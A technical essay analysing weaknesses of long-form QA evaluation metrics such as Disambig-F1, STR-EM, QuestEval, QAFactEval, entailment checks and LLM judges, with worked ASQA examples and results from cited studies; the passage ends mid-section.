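A good long-form answer supplies the detail that an ambiguous question lacks, but an answer that omits it can still earn credit because the reading-comprehension model is given the disambiguated question, which already contains it. Suppose an answer includes only the statement that the first Harry Potter film "came out on 16 November 2001". If the disambiguated question is when the film opened in cinemas, the model can return the date and the answer can score 1. Someone who asked the original question still wouldn't know whether this was the date of the premiere or the cinema release.

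T5's answer about the Pledge of Allegiance has this flaw. The question was when "under God" was added. The answer describes who wrote the Pledge and when Congress adopted it, and ends by saying that its wording last changed on Flag Day, June 14, 1954. The date is right, but the answer never mentions "under God", so it doesn't explain what changed.

The disambiguated questions supply the missing phrase. For the question of when "under God" was officially added, the reply "june 14, 1954" would score 1. The bill became law on the same day, so the question about that date could also score 1. The correct dates for the other three questions, in 1948 and 1951, aren't in the answer. Disambig-F1 could therefore be as high as 0.4, and STR-EM, which only measures whether the dates appear, would be 0.4.

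In the mayoral answer, the missing detail is the year:

| Year in the question | Reference | Possible reply | Token F1 | What T5's answer says about that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Rick Kriseman | kriseman | 1 | Both Baker and Kriseman won |
| 2017 | Rick Kriseman | rick baker | 0.5 | Both Baker and Kriseman won |
| 2013 | Rick Kriseman | rick kriseman | 1 | Nothing |
| 2009 | Bill Foster | any span, or none | 0 | Nothing |

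The reader should abstain on the 2013 question. But the answer says Kriseman won a mayoral election in the same city, and only the year differs. If the reader fails to account for the year, the invented 2016 election earns full credit for 2013. The whole answer could score from 0 to 0.67.

In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (2020), Welbl, Minervini and colleagues measured how often readers overlook such details. They replaced names in SQuAD 2.0 questions with other names of the same type, searching for replacements that raised the probability the reader gave to its original answer. One question asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after a Spanish attack. BERT, the model on which RoBERTa is based, correctly answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 98%. When they replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer", BERT gave the same answer with a probability of 99%.

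The search found such a question in 54.7% of cases for BERT and 34.5% for RoBERTa. The researchers inspected 100 of the altered questions, and 84 had a different answer or none. The success rates are worst-case results, because the search could try up to 7,680 versions of each question. Even with one round of swaps and 32 candidate names, it succeeded in 34% of cases for BERT. For a BERT reader trained on the original SQuAD, which has no unanswerable questions, the figure was 70%.

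Welbl and colleagues reduced the problem by adding randomly altered questions, labeled as unanswerable, to the training data. This lowered BERT's error rate from 54.7% to 18.9%, but it also lowered F1 on answerable questions from 77.1 to 72.2. A reader trained this way would give less undue credit but miss more deserved credit, which is a poor tradeoff when most long-form answers are correct.

A reader can also return an answer when it sees very little of the question. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, gave a BERT reader trained on SQuAD 2.0 only the first word of each question, such as "who". It scored 22.8. Abstaining every time would have scored about 50, so the reader must have returned a span for more than half of the unanswerable questions.

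In the same test on Natural Questions, a reader trained on that dataset scored 73.5 with the full question and 50.3 with only the first word. A program that returned the first person named for "who" questions, the first date for "when" questions, and so on scored 35.9. Finding a span of the right type is therefore enough for many questions.

This shortcut works only when the text has few candidates. Welbl and colleagues trained a smaller BERT reader on date questions whose paragraphs contained a single date, then tested it on paragraphs with several. It scored 58.2, compared with 81.7 for a reader trained on both kinds. A complete answer to an ambiguous question contains several names or dates, so a reader that relies on the shortcut often picks the wrong one, and the answer can lose credit. A poor answer that gives one correct date without explaining it can still earn credit, because the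 reader picks that date.

Training on unanswerable questions is meant to prevent this, but SQuAD 2.0 may not be demanding enough. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) cites an analysis by Mark Yatskar, who found that the dataset's unanswerable questions are generally easy to detect. Sen and Saffari found that fewer readers recognized an unanswerable question when it shared many words with the passage. This is a concern for long-form answers, which tend to repeat the question's wording.

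Undue credit seemed rare in the ASQA study, but the judges, like the model, worked from the disambiguated questions. If they accepted the date in the Pledge answer because the question mentioned "under God", that credit would have counted as deserved in the comparison.

### Denied, hedged and contradicted statements

T5's mayoral answer names two winners for 2017. The reader can return only one span, so it cannot signal that the text contradicts itself. The answer scores 1 if the reader returns "kriseman" and 0.5 if it returns "rick baker", because both men are called Rick. If the reader were equally likely to return either, the answer would average 0.75 on this question, compared with 0.5 for an answer that named only Baker. Adding the right name to a false answer therefore raises the expected score, even though a person couldn't tell from the result who won.

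Hedging can earn credit in the same way. If an answer says that Kriseman "may have won in 2013, although other accounts name Foster", the reader can copy "Kriseman" and score 1. The comparison with the reference ignores the hedge because the reply is just a name. An uncertain model could name two candidates for every question and might get credit for about half of the questions or more. No published experiment appears to have measured how often this happens.

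More evidence on denials comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which tested a large BERT reader that scored 93.2 F1 on SQuAD. The tests used short texts generated from templates, such as "Aaron is not a writer. Rebecca is." When asked who is a writer, the reader gave the wrong name in 67.5% of these tests. It failed every test with the negation in the question, such as "Who is not an actor?", but few disambiguated questions take that form.

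The reader's mistakes also followed stereotypes. When the text said that a man was not a doctor and a woman was, the reader wrongly picked the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time, but it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time when the roles were reversed. It may therefore be most likely to miss a denial when the denied claim seems plausible. This is worrying for scoring because when a model denies a true fact, the denied claim is the reference answer.

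Words other than "not" can also change what a sentence claims. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, used a program to write reports of fictional football matches, averaging about 174 words. In one report, Naomi Daniel scores from 26 metres and Amanda Collins from 23, and the question is who scored the farthest goal. The program then changed the first sentence so that Daniel "almost" scored, "couldn't" score or "was prevented from" scoring, which makes Collins the right answer. They tested 12 reader configurations trained on four datasets. Larger models tended to do better, but all of them did poorly.

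In a follow-up study, *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities*, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2024) trained the smaller version of RoBERTa on the original SQuAD. Of the reports it had answered correctly before the change, it got only 11% right afterwards. A reader like this could give full credit to an answer claiming that Louis-Philippe "almost" took the throne in 1830.

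Adding 1,000 altered reports to the training data raised the figure from 11% to 92%. To check what the reader had learned, Schlegel and colleagues moved "almost" to a place where it doesn't affect the answer, as in "She scored a goal from almost 25 metres away". A reader trained on a similar mix of examples got only 0.03% of these right, because it had learned to avoid any sentence that contained such a word. Like the defense that Welbl and colleagues tried, this training would reduce the credit given to false text but deny credit to some correct text.

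These figures come from readers trained on the original SQuAD. The reader in ASQA was trained on SQuAD 2.0 and may behave quite differently. Sen and Saffari negated the questions in five datasets and recorded how often readers still gave the original answer. The reader trained on SQuAD 2.0 did so less than 3% of the time, while the others did so 48% to 94% of the time. This low rate doesn't necessarily show that the reader can process negation, because 85% of the questions containing "n't" in its training data and 89% of those containing "never" were unanswerable. It could do well by abstaining whenever a question contained either one.

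Their test negated the questions, while in long-form scoring the denial is usually in the answer. But Tran and Kretchmar used distractors with "not" in the text, and these often made a RoBERTa reader trained on SQuAD 2.0 abstain. With such a reader, a denial may be more likely to make a correct answer lose credit than to make a false answer gain it. The risk of undue credit is greater with readers trained only on the original SQuAD.

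Negation remained difficult for newer models, which is why *CONDAQA* (2022) introduced 14,182 questions about Wikipedia passages that contain it. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reviews later work on large language models. Truong and colleagues (2023) found that larger models were no better at noticing negation, and sometimes worse, unless they had been trained to follow instructions. Elkins and Chun (2026) found that open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when a prompt contained a simple negation. These tasks differ from copying a span from a long-form answer, but the results suggest that using a larger model wouldn't automatically fix the problem.

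### Longer answers and pasted passages

A longer text gives the reader more spans to choose from. It can also make abstention rarer, because the pipeline keeps only the lowest no-answer score when a text fills several windows. Suppose the reader has a 5% chance of scoring some span above abstention in an irrelevant window. Over six such windows, if these chances are independent, it will return a span at least 26% of the time. An abstention never earns credit, but a span can, provided it shares words with the reference.

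The ASQA results show how much length can help. Besides JPR@1, which returns one Wikipedia passage, Stelmakh and colleagues tried JPR@5, which returns five. They don't list JPR@5's score, but they report that it was 14.4 points below T5 with the writers' source material (59.2) and 32.6 below the human reference answers (77.4), so it scored 44.8.

| Answers | Average words | Disambig-F1 | ROUGE-L | DR |
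|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, given one passage | 63 | 21.2 | 40.3 | 29.2 |
| T5, given five passages | 72 | 26.4 | 43.0 | 33.7 |
| One pasted passage | 197 | 25.8 | 30.5 | 28.1 |
| Five pasted passages | about 980 | 44.8 | at most about 12 | at most about 24 |
| People, ambiguous question only | 74 | 39.0 | 45.8 | 42.3 |

The length for five passages assumes that each is as long as the first. The derivation of the ROUGE-L and DR limits follows.

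Five passages pasted together as an answer scored 5.8 points higher on Disambig-F1 than answers written by people who had researched the question. They also scored 18.4 points higher than T5's answers, although T5 had the same five passages to work from. Stelmakh and colleagues concluded that T5 loses information when it summarizes the passages, or writes things that are inconsistent with them. This is probably true, and both printed examples support it. But the gap also means that a developer could gain 18 points by removing T5 and returning the passages themselves.

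Most of this credit is probably for true statements, since the passages come from Wikipedia and human judges found more of the needed facts in JPR@1's single passages than in T5's answers. But a reader given five passages would have to read about 980 words to find what the human writers explained in 74.

Sentence order has little effect on how well an extractive reading-comprehension model answers questions. When Sen and Saffari shuffled the sentences in each SQuAD 2.0 passage, F1 fell only from 75.6 to 70.5. A long-form answer that merely lists relevant sentences can therefore score nearly as well as one that connects them into an explanation.

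Stelmakh and colleagues report that pasting five passages instead of one raised Disambig-F1 from 25.8 to 44.8, even though five passages contain many more competing names and dates. These distractors therefore don't prevent gains from pasting. The paper argues that distractors make the metric hard to game by listing all the short answers without context. The pasted passages don't test that claim because they provide context, and a bare list of names might well do worse.

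Their other safeguard, ROUGE-L, works better against pasting. Human reference answers average 64.8 words. Even if five pasted passages, totaling 980 words, contained every one of those words in order, their ROUGE-L would be only about 2 × 64.8 / (980 + 64.8) = 0.12, or 12 points. Their DR would then be at most √(44.8 × 12), or about 23 to 24, which is lower than that of every system in the table, including the single passage.

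An evaluator loses this protection against padding by reporting Disambig-F1 without DR, or by using ROUGE-L recall in DR, as Han and colleagues did. Moderate padding also lowers DR much less than pasting five passages does. A single passage pasted as the answer is about three times as long as the answer T5 writes from it, but its DR is only 1.1 points lower.

More recent results show that longer answers don't always score higher. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Document Structure Awareness*, report answer length because they think long outputs may inflate recall scores. They compared their system on ASQA with the method from *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (2024) and a variant of that method, with ChatGPT writing the answers for all three.

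| System | Average words | Exact match | Disambig-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 49.1 | 46.1 | 37.1 |
| Atomic Self-Consistency | 101.2 | 44.1 | 32.2 |
| Atomic Self-Consistency, variant | 106.7 | 45.0 | 31.9 |

The shortest answers scored highest on both measures, and their lead was larger on Disambig-F1. This fits the idea that extra text makes the reading-comprehension model less accurate. But the systems also used different methods to find and select their source material, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. A direct test would be to add irrelevant or repeated sentences to the same answers and score them again.

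## Can a reader check claims that no reference question covers?

Disambig-F1 covers only the facts in its reference questions, so an invented third king may not lower an answer's score. To check such a claim, an evaluator can reverse the procedure by drawing questions from the generated text and looking up the answers in a trusted source. Researchers developed this design for summaries, where the original article serves as the source.

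### Questions written from the generated text

Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, break the procedure into five steps:

1. Select spans from the generated text, usually all the names and noun phrases.
2. Have a model write a question for each span, with the span as its answer.
3. Give the reader each question with the generated text, and discard the question if the reader doesn't return the original span.
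4. Give the reader the remaining questions with the trusted source.
5. Compare each reply with the original span.

The score is the average similarity over the remaining questions:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ sim(pᵢ, aᵢ)

Here n is the number of questions, aᵢ is a span from the generated text, pᵢ is the answer the reader extracts from the source, and sim is a similarity measure such as token F1.

Suppose a model writes, "Charles X abdicated on 2 August 1830. Louis-Philippe took the throne in Versailles on 9 August." The place is wrong, because Louis-Philippe took the throne in Paris. With an accurate source, the results might be:

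| Span | Question | Reply from the source | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles X | Who abdicated on 2 August 1830? | Charles X | 1 |
| 2 August 1830 | When did Charles X abdicate? | 2 August 1830 | 1 |
| Louis-Philippe | Who took the throne on 9 August? | Louis-Philippe | 1 |
| Versailles | Where did Louis-Philippe take the throne? | Paris | 0 |
| 9 August | When did Louis-Philippe take the throne? | 9 August | 1 |

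The text scores 0.8 under the reversed design, which measures precision. Its Disambig-F1, which measures recall, could be 1, since the text names both kings and neither reference question covers the place. If the model had written only the first sentence, it would score 1 under the reversed design and 0.5 on Disambig-F1.

Two metrics introduced this approach. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) presents QAGS, which uses 20 questions about each summary and compares the reader's answers from the summary with its answers from the article. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) compares the answer from the article directly with the span of the summary that the question was generated from. *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) applies the design to dialogue. It compares answers using an entailment model, which judges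 whether one text follows from another, so "LA" can match "Los Angeles".

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, ask questions in both directions. Their precision is the formula above with token F1 as the similarity. For recall, they write questions from the article and check whether the summary answers them:

recall = Σ w(q) × (1 − P(no answer | summary, q)) / Σ w(q)

The weight w(q) is the estimated importance of question q. This recall differs from Disambig-F1 because it gives credit for any confident reply, even a wrong one. Precision and recall measure different qualities. In tests against human ratings of news summaries, precision alone had a correlation of 46.5 with factual consistency and 22.2 with relevance, while recall alone had correlations of 30.5 and 37.6.

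Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, tested several options for each step and kept the best combination. They used it to decide whether summaries from six datasets contained any factual error. It averaged 77.8% balanced accuracy, compared with 75.7% for the best entailment metric and 50% for guessing. Replacing the question-writing model with a weaker one lowered accuracy on the validation data from 77.5% to 67.0%, while changing the reader lowered it by at most 1.8 points. The best question-writing model copied most of the summary sentence into each question, which gave the reader more words to match.

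### Finding the error as well as detecting it

Because these metrics score one span at a time, they should also show which details are wrong. Kamoi and colleagues tested this for QAFactEval and the precision half of QuestEval, using two datasets in which people had marked the false words in summaries of news articles. GD21 contains one-sentence summaries in the style of XSum, a set of BBC articles. CLIFF has one part with similar XSum summaries and another with longer summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles (CNN/DM). They used half of each dataset to set the thresholds and tested the metrics on the rest, which was 46 summaries from GD21 and 150 from each part of CLIFF.

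A very simple baseline marks each noun, number, adjective and pronoun in a summary as false if it doesn't appear in the article. A second baseline, DAE, is an entailment model that checks each grammatical link between words.

The question-based metrics judged whole summaries better than both baselines on GD21, about as well on CNN/DM and worse on CLIFF's XSum part. They were worse than exact match at finding the false spans on all three datasets. The table gives F1 scores for the spans that both question-based metrics evaluated, which favors these metrics because QAFactEval's filter had removed about 30% of the names and noun phrases.

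| Method | GD21 | CLIFF, CNN/DM | CLIFF, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| DAE | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

Five of the six gaps between exact match and the question-based metrics were statistically significant; the exception was QAFactEval on GD21. The scores are also low in absolute terms. If false spans were as common in this subset as in the full test sets, QuestEval barely beat a program that marks every span false, which would score about 0.18, 0.04 and 0.44.

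All of these figures leave out errors outside names and noun phrases, because the metrics only use questions whose answers are names or noun phrases. The omitted errors made up between 24% and 29% of the false words and were mostly verbs and prepositions. For example, if a long-form answer wrongly said that Louis-Philippe "refused" the throne, no question would have "refused" as its answer.

### Inherited errors

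A question written from a false sentence can repeat the falsehood. In the example above, a model that copies more of the sentence might generate the question "Who took the throne in Versailles on 9 August?" Nobody took the throne there, so a careful reader finds no answer in the source and abstains, and the correct span "Louis-Philippe" scores 0. If the question about the date failed in the same way, the text would score 0.4 instead of 0.8. A better reader wouldn't fix this, since abstaining is the right response to such a question.

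Kamoi and colleagues call these inherited errors. They counted how often questions written from false summaries contained one, and how often each metric accepted a true span when the question had such an error and when it didn't. Here, an invented detail is one the article doesn't support, not one the summary takes from the article and misuses.

| Metric and CLIFF part | Questions with an inherited error | True spans accepted, question repeats an invented detail | True spans accepted, no inherited error |
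|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval, CNN/DM | 26.4% | 93.9% | 98.7% |
| QuestEval, XSum | 48.4% | 30.5% | 56.0% |
| QAFactEval, CNN/DM | 45.3% | 65.4% | 92.8% |
| QAFactEval, XSum | 99.1% | 63.8% | 65.4% |

On XSum, 93.1% of QAFactEval's questions repeated at least one invented detail, and another 6.0% repeated only misused details. The rate is high because each XSum summary is a single sentence, QAFactEval copies most of that sentence into every question, and about a third of the words in a false summary are wrong.

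Kamoi and colleagues consider inherited errors a major reason why the metrics locate errors so badly. Three of the table's four rows support this. In the fourth, where nearly every question from a false summary has an inherited error, the metric accepted true spans almost as often when the question contained an invented detail as when it contained no error. Inherited errors are clearly harmful, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the metrics also rejected many true spans when the question had no error. The metric in the fourth row rejected about a third of them, and QuestEval accepted only 15.5% on GD21.

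The extra zeros do little harm when the task is to decide whether a summary contains any error, because they occur only in summaries that contain one and so push the score in the right direction. But they would distort a score meant to measure what share of a long-form answer is true. One wrong detail could lower a model's score much more in a long sentence full of facts than in a short one.

### Would better questions help?

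Short questions inherit fewer errors, but they can be too vague. In one example, a summary correctly says that Cambridgeshire had heavy rain. The question "Where was there heavy rain?" has one answer in the summary, but the article also mentions Norfolk and Lincolnshire. The reader may return those counties instead, and the metric would then mark Cambridgeshire as false.

To see whether people could choose the right level of detail, Kamoi and colleagues wrote 2,186 questions for 150 CLIFF summaries. For each span, they wrote the shortest question that was still clear from the summary, a long one with as much detail as was reasonable, and usually some in between. They then replaced QAFactEval's automatic questions with these. The human-written questions located errors no better than the automatic ones at any of the three lengths.

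Performance improved significantly when they picked the best question for each span in hindsight. But picking that question requires knowing which spans are false, which is what the metric is supposed to determine. They concluded that better question-writing models wouldn't solve the problem and recommended entailment models instead.

### What applies to human-written reference questions

People wrote ASQA's questions from Wikipedia before any model answered, so errors in a model's answer can't affect the questions. A reference question can still contain a mistake, but it is the same for every system. Vague questions should also be rarer, since each reference question has a single answer.

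The success of exact match applies only loosely here because Kamoi and colleagues' baseline, unlike STR-EM, looks up a summary's words in its article, and news summaries reuse many of the article's words.

The ASQA study tested Disambig-F1 only on averages, but a metric can rank systems or whole texts well and still be wrong about individual facts.

The reader's errors also affect both designs. Wang and colleagues checked 400 questions by hand and found that the reader answered 32.5% of them wrongly from the article, but only 1.75% wrongly from the one-sentence summary. Disambig-F1 should have fewer of these errors than the reversed design, since its reader searches a generated paragraph instead of a full article. However, the 1.75% figure makes the reader look more accurate than it is, because the questions came from the summary and the filter had removed those that the reader couldn't answer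 from it.

QAEval, the summary metric from Deutsch and colleagues, is closer to Disambig-F1 because it also measures recall. One of the researchers answered more than 5,000 QAEval questions by hand to check how well the reader did on summaries from the TAC 2008 competition and CNN/DM.

| Text | Questions with an answer | F1 for detecting an answer | Token F1 of replies | Replies judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
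| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0% | 92.0 | 94.5 | not tested |
| TAC 2008 | 14.2% | 52.4 | 47.2 | 84.3% |
| CNN/DM | 36.3% | 75.3 | 52.0 | 86.3% |

The last two columns cover only questions that both the person and the reader marked as answerable. Most of the replies were right, but they scored only about half on token F1 because the reference and generated summaries worded things differently. Wording differences should lower scores less for ASQA's names and dates. Detecting whether an answer exists is the more worrying problem, although part of the drop on TAC is because answerable questions are so rare there.

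Deutsch and colleagues then replaced each automatic step with a person. On a small TAC sample, QAEval's correlation with human ratings of individual summaries was 0.31. It rose to 0.43 with a human reader, 0.44 with a human comparing the answers and 0.58 with both. The manual Pyramid method reached 0.63. None of these differences was statistically significant. On the CNN/DM sample, the correlation barely changed, from 0.21 with the automatic steps to 0.22 with people.

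Averaging removes much of this noise. On the full TAC 2008 data, QAEval's correlation was 0.46 for individual summaries and 0.90 for systems. Each summary's score used about 110 questions, and each system's used more than 5,000. An ASQA answer has only two to six questions, so its score is likely to be much noisier.

Comparing answers more accurately doesn't always improve the final score. In *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch and Roth (2022) tested LERC, a model trained on 40,000 human ratings of how similar two answers are. On one set of CNN/DM summaries, LERC classified 88.0% of answer pairs correctly, compared with 79.5% for token F1. But replacing token F1 with LERC raised QAEval's correlation with human rankings of systems only from 0.77 to 0.80. Giving credit for any reply produced a correlation of 0.70,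 which was not significantly worse than LERC's. These summaries rarely contradicted their articles, so a reply was seldom false. Giving credit for any reply would be risky on ASQA, where a reply may be the right answer to a different interpretation of the question.

### Questions written and answered by large language models

Newer versions of the design replace the extractive reader with a large language model. In *LongSumEval*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one model to write and answer the questions. To measure coverage, the model writes 6 to 12 questions from the document and checks how many the summary answers. To measure consistency, it writes 4 to 10 questions from the summary, answers them from the document and compares those answers with the summary's. The researchers tested two open models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

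With the larger model, the consistency score had a Kendall correlation of up to 0.68 with human judgments on SummEval, a set of news summaries, compared with 0.57 for QuestEval. On government reports averaging more than 27,000 words, its correlations were between 0.03 and 0.27, and none was significant. Two of the datasets contain summaries from only one system each, so the score could rank only individual summaries. Its best correlations on these two datasets were 0.31 and 0.20.

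Human reviewers found that 98% of the larger model's questions had an answer in the document, and that 99% of its answers were consistent with the document. But only 60% of the question sets covered everything a summary should include. The reviewers seem to have checked questions written from the documents, so those questions could not have inherited errors from a false summary.

Inherited errors could be more harmful here than in a metric that only produces a score, because Nguyen and colleagues also use the mismatched answers as instructions for revising the summary. A question with a false premise could therefore lead the model to change a true statement. They didn't test whether this happens. When they revised all the summaries of scientific papers from one dataset, the average consistency score fell from 0.778 to 0.732, but it rose from 0.538 to 0.691 for the summaries that had started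 with low consistency.

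## Do substring matching, entailment models and LLM judges do better?

An evaluator who distrusts the extractive reader can search the long-form answer for the reference strings instead, or replace the reader with a larger model. Either method avoids some of the reader's errors but introduces others.

### Searching for the string

STR-EM searches for the answer strings directly, without a reader model that could pick a distractor instead of the right name or abstain. The score takes almost no compute and is the same on any computer.

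But the script also finds reference answers inside longer words and numbers. The reference "4" matches "1945", and after normalization "US" matches "because" and "Iran" matches "Miranda". Searching for whole words would prevent these matches, but an answer could still get credit for a correct name in the wrong role. T5's answer about St. Petersburg has an STR-EM of 0.67 without mentioning 2013, because it names Rick Kriseman, the reference answer for both 2013 and 2017. "Louis-Philippe never became king" would also earn full credit if the reference answer were Louis-Philippe.

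STR-EM also misses correct answers that are written differently from the reference answer. The table compares its score with the token F1 that the same words would earn if a reading-comprehension model extracted them.

| Words in the long-form answer | Reference | STR-EM | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Flag Day, June 14, 1954 | June 14, 1954 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 14 June 1954 | June 14, 1954 | 0 | 1 |
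| four seasons | 4 seasons | 0 | 0.5 |
| Louis Philippe | Louis-Philippe | 0 | 0 |

STR-EM allows extra words, which token F1 penalizes, but not a change of word order. Neither metric can handle a true paraphrase. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) gives the example of an answer about influential European film directors. String matching gives no credit for Federico Fellini, because the answer calls him "Il Maestro", but gives credit for Ingmar Bergman because the answer mentions his son.

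The two scores can be far apart on real answers. In the ASQA study, the T5 system that had the writers' source material scored 88.7 on STR-EM and 59.2 on Disambig-F1. The human reference answers' Disambig-F1 is 79% of their STR-EM, and at that ratio T5's Disambig-F1 would have been about 70. T5 could have scored 11 points lower because it used matching strings in the wrong context, or because its text was harder for the reading-comprehension model. People didn't judge this system, so it isn't known which score was more accurate.

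They did judge three sets of answers for which both scores are available:

| Answers | Human accuracy | STR-EM | Disambig-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, given five passages | 28.0 | 41.0 | 26.4 |
| One pasted Wikipedia passage | 36.1 | 45.0 | 25.8 |
| People, reference answers | 94.3 | 98.4 | 77.4 |

STR-EM is higher than the human score every time, by 4 to 13 points, and Disambig-F1 is lower by 2 to 17. STR-EM is furthest off for the weakest system, whose text can contain the right string in a wrong statement, and Disambig-F1 is furthest off for the best answers. This suggests that STR-EM is less biased than Disambig-F1 for systems that are usually right, although the human scores again cover only 45 questions and the reference answers have unusually many exact matches.

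### What pasted text scores

String matching is easy to exploit, so Gao and colleagues tested two shortcuts on their ALCE benchmark. One returned the top retrieved passage, 100 words of Wikipedia, as the answer, and the other returned only that passage's first two sentences. They measured fluency with MAUVE, which compares generated texts statistically with human-written ones.

| Answer | Exact-match recall | MAUVE | Citation recall |
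|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, given five passages | 40.4 | 66.6 | 73.6 |
| Top passage | 35.1 | 20.8 | 99.4 |
| First two sentences of it | 18.9 | 67.2 | 98.7 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the benchmark detects both shortcuts. Exact match clearly detects the second, but only the fluency score detects the pasted passage. On exact match, the pasted passage gets 87% of ChatGPT's score and beats both Vicuna-13B (31.9) and a version of ChatGPT that could search while writing (32.4).

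Returning the top five passages as the answer would beat GPT-4's best result (44.4) by 12 points, because together they contain 56.8% of the short answers. MAUVE might not penalize the extra length, because the benchmark cuts each text to 100 words before computing the score. Anyone who reports exact-match recall should therefore report answer length too.

### Checking claims with an entailment model

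ELI5 questions such as "How do student loans affect getting a mortgage?" have no reference short answers, so Gao and colleagues use claim recall instead:

1. InstructGPT turns the human answer into three short claims, such as that student loans affect a borrower's debt-to-income ratio.
2. TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters, decides whether the generated answer implies each claim.
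3. The score is the share of the three claims that it implies.

This removes the dependence on wording. The model should accept an answer that says lenders compare what people owe with what they earn. Claim recall is also harder to inflate by pasting in a passage than word overlap is. A single pasted passage scored 19.1 on ROUGE-L, close to ChatGPT's 20.6, but only 3.0 on claim recall, compared with ChatGPT's 12.0.

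The method is subject to errors from two models. Gao and colleagues checked 120 of the claims by hand and found that 112 were relevant to the question and faithful to the human answer. They also labeled whether each of 40 generated answers implied its three claims, and TRUE's judgments matched 80.0% of these labels.

That accuracy is less reassuring than it sounds, because most answers omit most of the claims. If an answer covered 12% of the claims, a program that rejected every claim would be right 88% of the time. The errors could also skew recall in either direction. With a measured recall of 12% and a 20% error rate, the true recall could be as low as 8%, if TRUE was wrong about every claim it accepted, or as high as 32%, if all its errors were claims it wrongly rejected. Gao and colleagues report only the overall accuracy, not how many errors were of each kind.

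A system can also exploit an entailment model's mistakes. In another experiment, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each ASQA question, and TRUE selected the one whose citations seemed to support it best. This raised citation recall by 8.6 points when measured by TRUE (from 75.3 to 83.9), but by only 4.6 points when measured by human judges (from 74.7 to 79.3). So nearly half of the apparent gain came from choosing answers that TRUE overrated.

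Entailment could also catch answers that omit a condition in the disambiguated question. An evaluator could rewrite each question and its reference as a statement, such as "The first Harry Potter film opened in cinemas on 16 November 2001", and check whether the answer entails it. An answer that says only that the film "came out" on that date shouldn't pass. Gao and colleagues didn't try this on ASQA.

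### Three ways to use a large language model

The closest replacement for the extractive reader is a large language model that does the same job. In ProxyQA, which Tan and colleagues introduced in 2024, people write a broad question and a set of narrower ones with known answers. One model writes a long text answering the broad question. A second model uses that text to answer the narrower questions, and the score depends on how many it gets right. Unlike an extractive reader, the second model can add numbers, combine two sentences or read a table, but it can also answer from memory instead of from the text.

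The second design checks the answer for a list of required facts, often called nuggets, instead of using questions. TREC, an evaluation series run by the U.S. standards institute NIST, used this method for definition questions in 2003. Assessors marked each nugget as vital or acceptable, then looked for it in the systems' answers. In more recent versions, a language model looks for the nuggets in the answers and sometimes also writes them.

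LongRecall is a detailed version of this. It splits both the reference and the generated answer into self-contained facts. For each reference fact, it first finds generated facts with similar words and uses a language model to check whether they imply the reference fact. If they don't, it searches again by meaning, using numerical representations of the text, and repeats the check. Recall is the share of reference facts that pass either check. The judging model receives only a few candidates at a time, which makes a wrong verdict easier to trace.

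The third design starts from the generated answer. FActScore, by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), splits the answer into small facts, checks each against Wikipedia and reports the share that the source supports. This catches an invented third king of France in 1830, which the other two designs ignore. But an answer with only one safe, true statement can score 100%. SAFE, a 2024 successor that checks facts with Google searches, comes with a recall measure to correct for this. Recall is the number of supported facts divided by a chosen target K, capped at 1. With K = 10, an answer with four supported facts out of five has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4, and their harmonic mean is 0.53. Any four supported facts would give the same recall, so it doesn't show whether the answer names both kings.

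### How often the models get it wrong

Early results on ASQA favored language models as judges. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* that GPT-4's grades had a correlation of 76.2 with human judgments, compared with 47.8 for a dataset-specific metric. Xian and colleagues' later ratings also favored GPT-4o, but not every language model.

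The prompt can make as much difference as the model. Ardestani and colleagues compared LongRecall with string matching and with a judge that saw all the reference and generated facts in one long prompt. They used QAMPARI and RoMQA, whose questions have lists of answers, and ExpertQA, which has free-form answers to questions from specialists. The table gives F1 for deciding which reference facts an answer covers.

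| Method | QAMPARI | RoMQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| One long prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| LongRecall, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| LongRecall, Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

String matching easily beat the LLM judge with the long prompt when the answers were lists of names. The judge often matched a reference fact to itself instead of finding it in the generated answer, so it marked missing facts as present. On ExpertQA, where answers are whole sentences, string matching was useless.

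The correct labels in this test came from another model, Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had compared its labels with their own on 80 pairs of facts from each of two datasets. Agreement was high but not perfect (kappas of 0.87 and 0.82, where 1 is complete agreement), so the large differences in the table are better supported than the small ones.

They also checked LongRecall by hand on 50 difficult cases from each dataset. The table's last column gives the difference between the two error rates in percentage points, which is how far the errors would raise or lower the measured recall on these cases.

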